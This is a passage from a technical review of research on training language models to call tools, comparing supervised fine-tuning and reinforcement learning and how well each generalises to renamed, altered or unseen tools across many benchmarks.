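| Gorilla, trained without documentation | 44.4 | 59.1 | 83.2 |

ToolLLaMA was not trained on APIBench, yet it came within about 7 points of the better Gorilla model in every comparison. This is a fair test on a new dataset, but an easy one, because the documentation given to the model includes the call itself and a code example. In Patil and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 reached 95.0% on TensorFlow Hub with the same documentation and no fine-tuning for the task.

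Finding the right documentation was much harder. When ToolLLaMA relied on its retriever, its accuracy fell to 16.8% on Hugging Face, 51.2% on Torch Hub and 40.6% on TensorFlow Hub. Gorilla did about as badly with an ordinary keyword search.

Gorilla's scores on APIBench don't measure generalisation to unseen APIs. Patil and colleagues divided the pairs of requests and APIs at random between training and testing, and each API had about ten requests, so most of the tested APIs would also have been in the training data. Their comparison of versions trained with and without documentation is more useful, because it separates reading documentation from remembering APIs. The version trained with documentation scored zero on all three APIBench collections when the documentation was missing. The other version had not learned to use documentation, and adding the correct documentation to its prompt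 lowered its score on Hugging Face from 71.7% to 45.6%.

Patil and colleagues also changed the documentation after training. For a request to remove the background from a picture, Gorilla first wrote a call that loads `fcn_resnet50`. When the documentation listed `fcn_resnet101` instead, Gorilla's call loaded that model. Gorilla also updated its call when the repository hosting the model changed. Patil and colleagues concluded that Gorilla can keep up with changing APIs without retraining.

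The evidence is two worked examples, with no success rate. Both changes replace one piece of text with another, as renaming `renew_loan` would. Neither resembles the harder case in which `days` keeps its name but counts from a different date. Still, the result fits the comparison above. A model trained to copy from its documentation will use a new name, but it will also copy from the wrong page if the search returns one.

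### Scores before and after fine-tuning

*ToolLLM* contains no score for LLaMA-2 before fine-tuning, so the gain over the starting model is unknown. Qin and colleagues instead tested Vicuna and Alpaca, two chat models built on the original LLaMA, and both scored zero throughout the results table. Two smaller projects from the same year did test their models before and after fine-tuning.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *GPT4Tools*, used LoRA to fine-tune three models with 13 billion parameters on about 71,000 examples, half of which use tools. There were 23 tools for analysing and generating images. The test added eight new ones, such as cropping an object or detecting faces. An attempt succeeded if the model was right about whether to use a tool, named the right one and gave arguments close enough to the reference. The success rates, in per cent:

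| Model | Seen tools, before | Seen tools, after | New tools, before | New tools, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 0.0 | 93.2 | 0.0 | 78.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 3.2 | 66.4 | 2.0 | 69.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 12.4 | 94.1 | 26.2 | 90.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | not fine-tuned | 91.5 | not fine-tuned |

All three models improved greatly on new tools. Vicuna's gap between seen and new tools is only 3.5 points, but GPT-3.5, which had trained on neither set, scored 6.7 points higher on the new tools. The test on new tools was evidently easier, probably because it left out requests that depend on earlier turns of a conversation. After allowing for the easier test, Vicuna's gap is about 10 points and OPT's is more than 20. The new tools were also simple to call, since six of the eight take only an image file path.

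Some of the 64-point gain may be practice in formatting. Before fine-tuning, Vicuna was right about whether a new tool was needed in 84.4% of cases but named the right one in only 43.7%. The test harness required the tool's name and its input on separate, labelled lines, so a model that understood the request but missed this layout would have failed.

*ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) used far fewer examples and no working APIs. A language model expanded short descriptions of public APIs into full documentation. Language models then played the user, the assistant and the API. This produced 3,938 examples for 426 simulated tools.

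After fine-tuning on simulated tool use, Vicuna-13B's score rose from 16% to 70% on ten new simulated tools and from 12.3% to 61.4% on 11 real APIs, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-3.5 scored 75.0% and 72.8% on the same two sets without this fine-tuning. Most of the real APIs were simple lookups, such as public holidays, exchange rates and Chuck Norris jokes, but the transfer is still notable because the training data contained no real API responses.

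Tang and colleagues also ran the model on the GPT4Tools test, leaving out the few requests that need no tool. It succeeded in 83.7% of cases. Yang and colleagues' own Vicuna model, trained on 18 times as many examples, half of them on image tools, had reached 90.6%.

Their most useful experiment kept the number of examples fixed and varied the number of tools. The model's score on unseen tools rose from 51% with 10 tools in the training data to 70% with 400. This fits the idea that a model can memorise a few tools but has to use the documentation when there are many.

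### Later tests of the same methods and data

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Confucius*, found a much larger gap between seen and unseen tools. They retrained models by the methods of ToolLLaMA and GPT4Tools on their own dataset of 110 tools, then tested them on ten tools from the training data and ten new ones. The prompt listed ten candidates that a retriever had chosen, so the models had to pick out the right ones. One of the scores compares the sequence of tools that a model used with the sequence in a reference answer (100 is a perfect match):

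| Method or model | Seen tools | Unseen tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA's method | 63.0 | 34.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT4Tools's method | 74.1 | 46.2 | 27.9 |
| ChatGPT, not fine-tuned | 82.6 | 57.1 | 25.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, not fine-tuned | 67.8 | 27.1 | 40.7 |

Most of the drop must come from the unseen tools being harder, though Gao and colleagues treat it as a failure of the older methods to generalise. Neither ChatGPT nor Llama 2 was fine-tuned on these tools, yet ChatGPT lost nearly as much as the older methods and Llama 2 lost more. ToolLLaMA's method beat the untuned Llama 2 by 7.5 points on the unseen tools, a far smaller gain than in *GPT4Tools* and *ToolAlpaca*, and did about 5 points worse than Llama 2 on the seen tools. The untuned models had demonstrations in their prompts, which probably helped them most with the layout of a call.

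Some of the strongest criticism of ToolLLaMA has come from its own makers. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *ToLeaP*, five of whom had worked on ToolLLM, rebuilt the model on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. It failed 86.62% of the cases in RoTBench, a test of robustness, and 22.91% in another benchmark called Seal-Tools. It also failed at least a quarter of 70 BFCL cases that use APIs from RapidAPI, the source of its training data. (The paper gives both 25.7% and 28 cases, which would be 40%.)

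The most common error in the BFCL cases was copying a value from the request into the call without checking the format the API requires. A model could easily pick up this habit from ToolBench, whose requests supply values in a usable form. Chen and colleagues conclude that ToolLLaMA can't reliably use new tools, even from its own marketplace. However, they don't compare these failures with the model's results on familiar tools, so the size of the gap is unknown. They also estimate that at least 10% of the errors in their study come from mistakes in the benchmarks.

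The starting models have changed even more than the tests. In 2023 an open model of this size could barely write a valid call, and almost any training on tool use improved it. Developers can now start from a model like Qwen3-32B, which already calls tools well, so its performance can fall much further. In the later SynthAPI study, models fine-tuned on ToolAlpaca's data mostly scored below their starting models on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps.

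## Training on one tool dataset and testing on another

Recent models already call tools well before fine-tuning, so training them on one set of tools can make them worse at using others. A popular explanation is that SFT makes a model memorise its examples, while RL teaches it something more general. If so, a company that expects its APIs to change should train with RL, despite the extra computing. This explanation comes from experiments with card games and street maps, and two groups applied it to tool calling in 2025.

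### Where the claim comes from

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and tested it with one rule changed in each. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model chose from compass directions such as "northeast" in training and from turns such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt stated the rules each time, so the model had the information it needed to follow them.

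Both methods started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of compute. With the new directions, further SFT lowered the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%. In the text version of the card game, SFT lowered the success rate from 11.5% to 3.4%, and RL raised it to 15.0%.

The navigation test resembles giving a model familiar tools under new names, so the result interested tool-use researchers. But the comparison involves more than SFT versus RL. The shared checkpoint had already had some SFT, because the original model's answers were too disorderly to score during RL. RL also failed to recover performance when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. And the RL model could revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. RL improved the card game score under the new rule by about 6 points with up to ten attempts, but by only 0.5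 with one.

Later experiments suggest that the training data matter more than the slogan implies. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the failure to using the same instructions in every training example, because a model can learn such examples without using the instructions. With well-chosen examples, SFT generalised as strongly as RL in the paper's tests, which included a version of the card game.

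The amount of data may also matter. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did less well, but RL had learned from eight attempts per problem. When SFT also used eight attempts, including the wrong ones, it generalised about as well as RL. The best SFT version did better than RL, but 90% of its solutions came from the RL-trained model, so it still depended on RL.

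*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many of these comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, rather than whether it gains new ones. In tool calling, a model that scores lower on unseen tools after training has lost some of the ability it already had.

### ToolRL and Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1

In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO and a reward that gives partial credit. A response gets one point for the right format and between −3 and 3 for its calls. The score for the calls depends on how many items are right: the tool's name, the set of parameter names and each value. Suppose the model calls `renew_loan` with the right loan number but 7 days instead of 14. Three of the four items are right, so the call scores 6 × ¾ − 3 = 1.5, and the format point brings the total to 2.5 out of 4.

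They used 4,000 examples: 2,000 from a dataset called ToolACE, 1,000 from xLAM, and 1,000 from Hammer with random tool and parameter names, so that the model had to rely on the descriptions. They then tested the models on BFCL and on API-Bank, a benchmark of dialogues with 73 tools. The overall accuracy, in per cent:

| Model | BFCL, before | BFCL, SFT | BFCL, GRPO | API-Bank, before | API-Bank, SFT | API-Bank, GRPO |
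|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 30.7 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 | 47.1 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 59.1 |

GRPO improved every model on both tests, while SFT made the 7B model worse on both. This is weaker support for the slogan than it appears, because the SFT examples also contained written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, whereas GRPO let each model develop its own. The 7B model may have got worse because it was imitating another model's reasoning, not because of SFT itself.

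Qian and colleagues also report that GRPO generalised to a new goal, declining to call irrelevant tools. GRPO raised the 3B model's accuracy on this task from 56.0% to 84.9%, compared with 75.1% after SFT. The goal wasn't entirely new, though, because they describe the ToolACE examples as teaching a model when to call a tool and when to answer directly.

In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a simpler reward. A response earned 1 if its format, tool name and arguments were all correct, and 0 otherwise. Their 7B model, trained on xLAM and part of ToolACE, averaged 84.8% on the single-turn parts of BFCL, slightly above GPT-4o's 84.0%.

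Their comparison of methods is fairer than the one in *ToolRL* because it includes SFT both with and without DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With the same 5,518 ToolACE examples, SFT on the calls alone scored 81.5%, SFT with the reasoning scored 82.7% and RL scored 83.2%, half a point above the better version of SFT. SFT on half the data followed by RL on the other half did no better than RL alone.

The gains over the starting model are less certain because the two papers report different scores for it. On BFCL's "live" requests, which come from real users, *ToolRL* reports 53.5% for Qwen2.5 7B before training. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* reports 67.4% in one table and 61.1% in another, so the gain from its training is either 13 or 19 points. Different prompts probably explain much of the discrepancy, so some of the reported gains may come from learning a particular prompt's format.

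Results on partial credit also conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered their model's score by 1 to 2 points, and suspected that the model was being rewarded for superficial features. Qian and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing reward scored lower than partial credit, by 1.6 points for the 3B Qwen model and 8 points for Llama. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on the 4,000 *ToolRL* examples, and partial credit scored higher on API-Bank, at 64.3% against 60.5%.

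They also found a flaw in the *ToolRL* reward, which gives credit for arguments even if the tool is wrong. If the library had an `extend_reservation` tool with the same two parameters, calling it by mistake with the right values would earn 2.5 points, the same as extending the right loan by the wrong number of days. When the reward counted arguments only for the right tool, the API-Bank score rose to 66.7%.

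Neither of the 2025 papers compares seen with unseen tools. Zhang and colleagues did vary the training data, but only for one 7B model and only with RL. On BFCL, that model averaged 82.0% after training on xLAM alone, 83.6% after ToolACE alone, and 84.8% after both.

### Three datasets and six model sizes

Laskar and colleagues trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using every combination of three methods and four training sets. The methods were SFT, GRPO, and SFT on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half. The training sets were xLAM, ToolACE, a third dataset called Glaive, and a mixture of all three. They tested the 72 resulting models on 1,000 held-out examples from each dataset and measured exact match.

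On held-out examples from a model's own training dataset, SFT was the best method in 15 of 18 settings and always beat the starting model. These tests mostly measure how well a model handles new requests in a familiar style. The cross-dataset tests are more relevant to unseen tools, although the study doesn't report how many tools the datasets share. GRPO scored highest in 29 of the 54 cross-dataset settings, SFT in 19 and the combination in 6, but GRPO's average lead over SFT was only 0.8 points.

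That average is misleading because 18 of the 54 settings don't test transfer to a new dataset. The models in those settings were trained on the mixture, which includes data from the test dataset. SFT leads GRPO by an average of 0.5 points in these 18 settings, while GRPO leads by 1.4 points in the other 36 and scores highest in 25 of them. The study includes no model trained on two datasets and tested on the third, which would have shown whether mixing helps with unseen data.

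The starting models' scores reveal more than the comparison between methods. These are the averages over the six model sizes, in per cent, with the mixture left out:

| Trained on | Tested on | Starting model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | xLAM | 73.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 |
| ToolACE | ToolACE | 26.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| Glaive | Glaive | 44.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| ToolACE | xLAM | 73.7 | 75.3 | 62.6 |
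| Glaive | xLAM | 73.7 | 64.8 | 76.5 |
| xLAM | ToolACE | 26.0 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| Glaive | ToolACE | 26.0 | 23.2 | 28.0 |
| xLAM | Glaive | 44.1 | 42.5 | 44.4 |
| ToolACE | Glaive | 44.1 | 43.8 | 44.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on xLAM raised the xLAM score by 14 points, but SFT on ToolACE raised it by less than 2 and SFT on Glaive lowered it by 9. Most of what the models learned from SFT was evidently specific to the dataset they were trained on.

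In the 36 individual settings behind the last six rows, the model scored lower after SFT than before it in 24, higher in 11 and the same in 1. After GRPO, it scored lower in 6, higher in 26 and the same in 4. Many of these differences are too small to matter, since one point is only ten test examples. Scores fell by more than two points in 10 settings after SFT and in 3 after GRPO. The median change from the starting model's score on another dataset's tools was −1.1 points for SFT and +1.1 for GRPO.

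SFT did less damage to larger models. After training on Glaive, the 0.6B and 1.7B models lost 20.5 and 24.6 points on xLAM. The 4B model lost 8.2, the next two sizes lost about 1, and the 32B model gained 2.2. A larger model may have more capacity to learn one dataset's patterns without losing its general skill.

Combining the methods, with SFT followed by GRPO, left the model scoring below its starting point in 27 of the 36 settings, more often than either method alone. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that SFT before RL helps mainly when the original model is weak and can do harm when it is strong. That would explain why this result differs from Chu and colleagues' experiment, in which RL failed without SFT.

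### Why some models collapsed

All three of GRPO's large falls occurred when models trained on ToolACE were tested on xLAM. The 0.6B model fell from 66.0% to 46.8%, the 4B model from 76.6% to 41.4% and the 32B model from 78.3% to 57.0%. The other three sizes improved. GRPO's average lead over SFT across the 36 settings is 1.4 points, and would be 3.9 without the three falls, but dropping GRPO's worst results while keeping SFT's would be unfair. The median lead, which extreme results hardly affect, is 2.2 points.

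Laskar and colleagues don't explain the collapses, but the models may have stopped making several calls at once. In the xLAM training data, 54.2% of examples need more than one call, compared with 17.2% in ToolACE and none in Glaive. If the test examples are similar, a model that always made exactly one call could score at most about 46% on xLAM. If it got 90% of the single-call examples right, it would score 41%, almost exactly the 4B model's result. The smallest models after SFT on Glaive scored 45.5% and 43.5%, which also fits, although the 32B model's 57.0% shows that it still sometimes made several calls.

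The reward may have contributed. If a request needs two calls and the model makes only one, correctly, it gets 0.85: the full 0.2 for format, half of the 0.3 for tool names and the full 0.5 for arguments. GRPO training therefore only weakly encourages the model to add the second call, whereas exact match counts the response as a failure.

RL can also break the format of the calls. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained a 1.5B Qwen model with GRPO on multi-turn BFCL tasks, and its score fell from 3.5% to zero. Training had made the model far too likely to produce the special markers that open a tool call or end a turn, so it began to insert them into ordinary sentences and eventually produced almost nothing else.

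It could still use tools, however. Hao and colleagues tested it on ACEBench, which contains tools absent from the training data, once in the call format used in training and once in ACEBench's own format. The average scores, in per cent:

| Model | New tools, training format | New tools, new format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| After SFT | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| After GRPO | 0.0 | 24.8 |

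After SFT, the model was so closely tied to the training format that it scored zero in the new one. After GRPO, it scored zero in the training format but did almost as well as before in the new one. Both zeros understate how well the model could still use new tools, so a low score can come from the format rather than the tools.

A breakdown of this kind could explain the ToolACE results only if it were partial, since a model that couldn't write a valid call would score near zero on xLAM. Reading the collapsed models' outputs would quickly show whether this happened, and any developer who trains with GRPO should check their own model's outputs before deployment.

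### What else changes with the dataset

The datasets differ in much more than their tools. The training examples, after Laskar and colleagues removed near-duplicates, break down as follows:

| | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 56,443 | 9,715 | 46,204 |
| No tool call needed | 0.0% | 56.1% | 73.3% |
| Several calls at once | 54.2% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Several turns of conversation | 0.0% | 4.5% | 92.6% |

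xLAM contains no requests that a model should answer without a tool. If a model trained on xLAM then calls a tool unnecessarily on Glaive, it has made an error about when to call tools, but it may still be able to use every schema correctly. Likewise, a model trained on Glaive can write correct calls for xLAM's tools and still fail because it stops after the first one.

These differences matter in practice because a company's requests will also differ from any public dataset. But to measure how much unseen tools alone lower performance, researchers have to keep the requests fixed and change only a tool's name or schema structure.

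The share of requests that need no call also raises a question about the ToolACE and Glaive scores. Under the study's scoring rule, a model that never called a tool should get all of those requests right. If the test examples resemble the training examples, it would score about 56% on ToolACE and 73% on Glaive. Yet no model in the study scored above 33.1% on ToolACE or 48.3% on Glaive, even after training on thousands of these examples. Either the test sets contain a different mix of requests or the scoring treats refusals differently from the study's description. The xLAM results deserve the most weight because every xLAM request needs a call, which avoids this problem.

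The mixture is still a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know what the requests will look like. After SFT on it, the models averaged 82.5% on xLAM, 30.2% on ToolACE and 45.9% on Glaive, at most about 5 points below the models trained on the matching dataset alone. The mixture covers refusals, parallel calls and long conversations, so a model trained on it is less likely to learn patterns specific to one dataset.

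### LoRA against full fine-tuning

All of Laskar and colleagues' SFT results above used LoRA. They also tried SFT on all the weights of the 4B model. The scores on each model's own dataset, in per cent:

| Dataset | Starting model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6 | 88.0 | 80.4 |
| ToolACE | 28.1 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Glaive | 45.3 | 47.6 | 44.1 |

Full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA every time, and on two datasets the model scored lower than it had before training. Laskar and colleagues conclude that LoRA better preserves the model's existing ability to use tools. This is plausible, but they report no cross-dataset scores for full fine-tuning, which would test it directly. The two versions also used different learning rates, 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, and either might have done better with a different one. In Marek and colleagues' experiments on small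 models, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning, so Laskar and colleagues' result may not hold for other models and tasks.

Laskar and colleagues mention LoRA only for SFT, so GRPO apparently adjusted all the weights. Some of the difference between SFT and GRPO may therefore come from which weights each method trained.

GRPO also used more compute, and the study didn't control for this. Both methods went through the data twice, but GRPO generated and scored eight attempts for each request. In Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments, giving SFT a comparable number of solutions removed RL's advantage in generalisation. Nobody has run the same test for tool calling at this scale, so GRPO's small lead on new datasets could come from the extra attempts.

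The study tests only Qwen3 models and reports a single score for each setting. In *ToolRL*, GRPO clearly beat SFT on BFCL for all three Qwen models but only matched it for Llama, so the two methods may compare differently on other models. Repeated runs would show whether the 4B model collapses every time it is trained on ToolACE or whether this collapse happened by chance.

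## Renamed, altered and nameless tools in a controlled sandbox

In the OpenAgent project, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial world to separate the effect of unseen tools from that of new requests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples that use the same 12 tools, once with SFT on all the weights and once with GRPO. They then tested both models on 880 questions, altering the tools in a different way each time.

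### A map with twelve tools

The sandbox is a Python program with a database of places in Beijing. Random strings such as "tyxbwszy" replace the place names, and the training and test questions use different places, so the model can't answer from memory. Nine of the tools take one fact about a place and return another. One calculates distances, and two return discounted ticket prices.

The main lookups each work in one direction, from name to coordinates, from coordinates to phone number, and from phone number to name. To find the location for a phone number, the model must first call `caller_id_lookup` to get the name and then call `search_map_coordinates`. Questions take one to six calls.

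Unlike a live API, the sandbox doesn't change from day to day. Renaming one tool leaves the database and the correct answers the same, so the new name is the most likely cause of any drop in the score.

### The effect of each change

The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 800 steps of SFT and 280 of GRPO. Results for the name tests are averages over three tools, altered in turn, and those for the rule test are averages over two.

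| Change | Example | Starting model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | `get_adult_cost_by_name` | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Extra word in the name | `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` | 29.3 | 76.7 | 90.6 |
| Synonyms | `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Random string as name | `Tool_r6t7` | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name, use forbidden | The old price tool now covers service fees only | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
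| Calculation rule | The discounted price is 0.1 of the full price, not 0.5 | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Order of dependence | A name gives a phone number, not coordinates | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Domain | Clinics and check-ups, not places and tickets | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Both fine-tuned models beat the starting model in every row, so the training helped even with altered tools. But the SFT model lost accuracy in every test, while the GRPO model lost more than about 5 points in only two. In the tests that changed only one tool, many questions didn't need that tool, so the loss on the questions that needed it must be larger than the table shows.

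When `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` replaced the price tool's old name, the SFT model still scored 78.5%. In the forbidden-name test, the same new tool appeared alongside the old one, whose description now ruled out ticket prices, and the score fell to 40.8%. Both tests used the same new name, so the further loss of 38 points comes from the presence of the old name. The SFT model called the forbidden tool about five times as often as the GRPO model (23.4% against 4.8%). The starting model hardly called it (1.6%), so SFT evidently created this tendency.

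GRPO's score also fell on this test, to 64.3%, although the model rarely called the old tool. It made 2.4 calls per question instead of 2.7, so it may have skipped calls it needed.

A renamed tool can also lead to invented data. In one example, the tool list contained `search_for_map_coordinates`, but the SFT model called `search_map_coordinates` and got an error. It then requested the distance to coordinates that appeared nowhere in the conversation.

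In the rule test, the model has to calculate the full price from a discounted one. In one transcript, the SFT model correctly noted the new factor of 0.1, then wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94 instead of 188. Lv and colleagues attribute the error to the old factor of 0.5, but dividing by 0.5 would have given 37.6. The model's answer fits 0.2, the old factor for children's tickets.

Reversing the order of the tools caused the largest losses for both models. Some of the tools also had new names in this test, but renaming alone caused very little loss for GRPO, so the new order is probably the cause. In the transcripts, both models often followed the order from training even though the documentation gave the new one.

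The change of domain renames all 12 tools at once and rewords the requests, but it doesn't require a new kind of plan, because each medical tool corresponds to one map tool and the steps keep their order. Accuracy after the change was 96% of its original level with GRPO and 72% with SFT.

### More training and brittleness

Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT becomes more brittle as training goes on. The adult-price rule gives the clearest support. Between steps 200 and 800, the SFT model's accuracy with the original tools rose from 65.6% to 82.3%, but its accuracy with the new rule fell from 72.8% to 68.9%. (The higher score under the new rule at step 200 is odd. Incidental differences between the prompts may have mattered too, so gaps of a few points mean little.)

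Other results suggest the opposite. On the forbidden-name test for the price tool, the SFT model kept 32% of its original accuracy at step 200 and 50% at step 800. The share it kept also rose for one of the other two tools, and for two of the three tools with random names.

GRPO shows the more consistent decline by this measure. Across the three forbidden-name tests, it kept 82% to 93% of its accuracy at step 40 but only 70% to 80% at step 280. With the order reversed, the share fell from 69% to 48%. More training still raised its accuracy on the altered tools in all four cases, but raised its accuracy on the familiar ones more.

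SFT's results were also most erratic on the reversed-order test. The model scored between 13.4% and 16.9% at steps 200, 400 and 600, below the starting model's 20.2%, then rose to 39.7% at step 800. If training had stopped at step 600, SFT would have looked harmful on this test. Only repeated runs could show whether the late jump was luck.

### Reliance on names, or a lack of mistakes to learn from

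Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to "symbolic anchoring". In their view, SFT teaches the model to link a kind of request to a tool's name, while RL forces the model to use the descriptions by penalising wrong calls. The scores fit this explanation but don't test it, because the two methods also learned from different data. The SFT examples contained only successful solutions, while during GRPO the model made mistakes and received error messages.

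That difference alone could explain some of the results. In another test, a tool returned an error that named its replacement. The SFT model averaged 57.3% over three tools and the GRPO model averaged 89.1%. In a similar test, the distance tool returned a message that `mode=3` was now required. The GRPO model repeated its call with the new value, but the SFT model misread the message and looked up a phone number.

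In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of reliance on names. They measured this reliance by removing the list of tools from the prompt and having the model answer each request ten times, to see how often it named the same tool. They then applied five published methods for reducing wrong tool calls, three of which fine-tune the model. All five made the model's choice more consistent, which suggests a stronger attachment to particular names. The more a method strengthened this attachment, the worse the model did on average across original and altered tools (rank correlation 0.96 over ten combinations of method and model). This doesn't prove that the attachment causes the errors.

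### Perturbation-augmented fine-tuning

Lv and colleagues also tried to fix SFT by changing its data. In perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, a program alters some of the training examples and mixes them with the originals:

D = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α G(D_clean).

D_clean is the set of original examples, G is the program that alters them, and α is the share of altered examples, normally 0.3. The training loss is the same as in ordinary SFT.

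The program alters examples in three ways. The first inserts an unexpected response after a call, such as a notice that the tool has been replaced, followed by a corrected call for the model to learn. The second inserts an unrecoverable error and ends with a refusal. The third rewrites tool names and documentation with synonyms and small additions.

On the forbidden-name test for the price tool, ordinary SFT at 800 steps scored 40.8%, down from an original accuracy of 82.3%, a relative loss of 50.4%. With the altered data, the relative loss was only 4.1%, while GRPO's was 29.6%. The starting model fell from 29.3% to 20.6%, a relative loss of 29.8%, so the test is hard even for a model with no training on these tools.

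An ablation, in which the researchers used one kind of alteration at a time, shows what each contributes:

| Training data | Relative change in accuracy, forbidden name | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | −50.4% | 0.2% |
| With unexpected responses | −30.1% | 1.7% |
| With fatal errors | −38.9% | 99.2% |
| With rewritten names and documentation | −14.9% | 2.1% |
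| With all three | −4.1% | 99.6% |

Rewriting the names and documentation accounts for most of the improvement on the forbidden-name test. The model learns to refuse only from the fatal errors, which makes sense because the original data contain no refusals. The exact value of α matters less, with a loss of 6.9% at α = 0.2 and 5.3% at α = 0.4.

With better training examples, SFT kept far more of its accuracy on this test than GRPO did. This weakens the idea that SFT inevitably ties a model to the names it saw in training. It also agrees with *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, which argues that SFT's poor generalisation often comes from the training data.

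But the test favoured the remedy, because it used the same broad kinds of change as the training data, such as replaced tools, fatal errors and synonyms. Lv and colleagues generated the training alterations without reference to the test's specific patterns, so they didn't copy the test, but the general resemblance remains. They also give no absolute accuracy for the new model, so we can't tell whether it got worse with the original tools. The remedy's effect on reversed order is also unclear, because the "before" scores reported for that test are those of the domain test.

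### Earlier attempts: noisy names, masked names and outdated documentation

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had documented the problem with names well before this. It took 105 requests and added increasing amounts of noise to the names of tools and parameters, starting with misspellings, then random strings and reversed names, then names swapped between tools, and finally a combination of these changes. The newer version of ToolLLaMA chose the right tool for 70.5% of the clean requests and 43.8% of the noisiest. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 58.1%, and people's only from 88.6% to 85.7%.

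GPT-4 scored 77.1% with slight misspellings, lower than its 84.3% with random strings and reversed names. One reason is that the GPT models sometimes corrected the spelling. Given a tool named `predOict_aTge`, they called `predict_age`, which didn't exist.

Ye and colleagues also proposed a remedy, RoTTuning, a forerunner of perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. They added 10,500 examples with noisy names to 12,247 clean ones and trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with LoRA. The model chose the right tool for 76.2% of the clean requests and 63.8% of the noisiest, a smaller drop than GPT-4's.

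In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of functions and parameters with random strings during training, a method called function masking. For example, `renew_loan` might become `q7x`, with parameters `a1` and `k9`, and the reference answer changes to match. Memorising names no longer helps, so the model has to rely on the descriptions.

They also varied the share of masked examples while training a small Qwen model on the Seal-Tools dataset. With more masking, the model learned Seal-Tools more slowly but did better on API-Bank, a different benchmark. Names carry useful information, so a model trained without them loses some accuracy when the names are familiar and clear.

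Lin and colleagues also compared two models built on the same seven-billion-parameter base, one trained with masking and the other, xLAM, without it. On the Nexus Raven benchmark, the masked model scored 93.8 out of 100 for choosing functions, while xLAM scored 54.1. On the simpler part of API-Bank, xLAM scored higher, 90.1 to 83.5. The masked model had also trained on 7,500 extra examples in which no tool fits the request, so masking may not account for the whole difference.

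Both remedies assume that the prompt describes the current tool. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where it doesn't. In the paper's benchmark, the server changes the names, parameters and response formats of its APIs, but the prompt still contains the old documentation. If the model calls a retired API, it gets an error message that recommends the new one.

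Their method, ToolEVO, lets the model explore such an environment with a tree search. The model tries calls, reflects on the errors and writes updated tool descriptions into its own prompt. It then undergoes SFT on the successful attempts. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the easier questions. The changed APIs differ from those used in ToolEVO's training.

| Model and training | Original APIs | Changed APIs |
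|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, starting model | 35.5 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary SFT | 70.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, starting model | 48.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2 7B, ordinary SFT | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2 7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 | 65.3 |

Ordinary SFT improved Llama by 35 points with the original APIs and 10 points with the changed ones, and Qwen by 21 and 5 points. ToolEVO kept most of its gain because its training data contained failures and recoveries, similar to the unexpected responses in Lv and colleagues' data. But ToolEVO depends on helpful error messages. If the library changed what `days` means, the old call would still succeed, so the model would get no error message to warn it.

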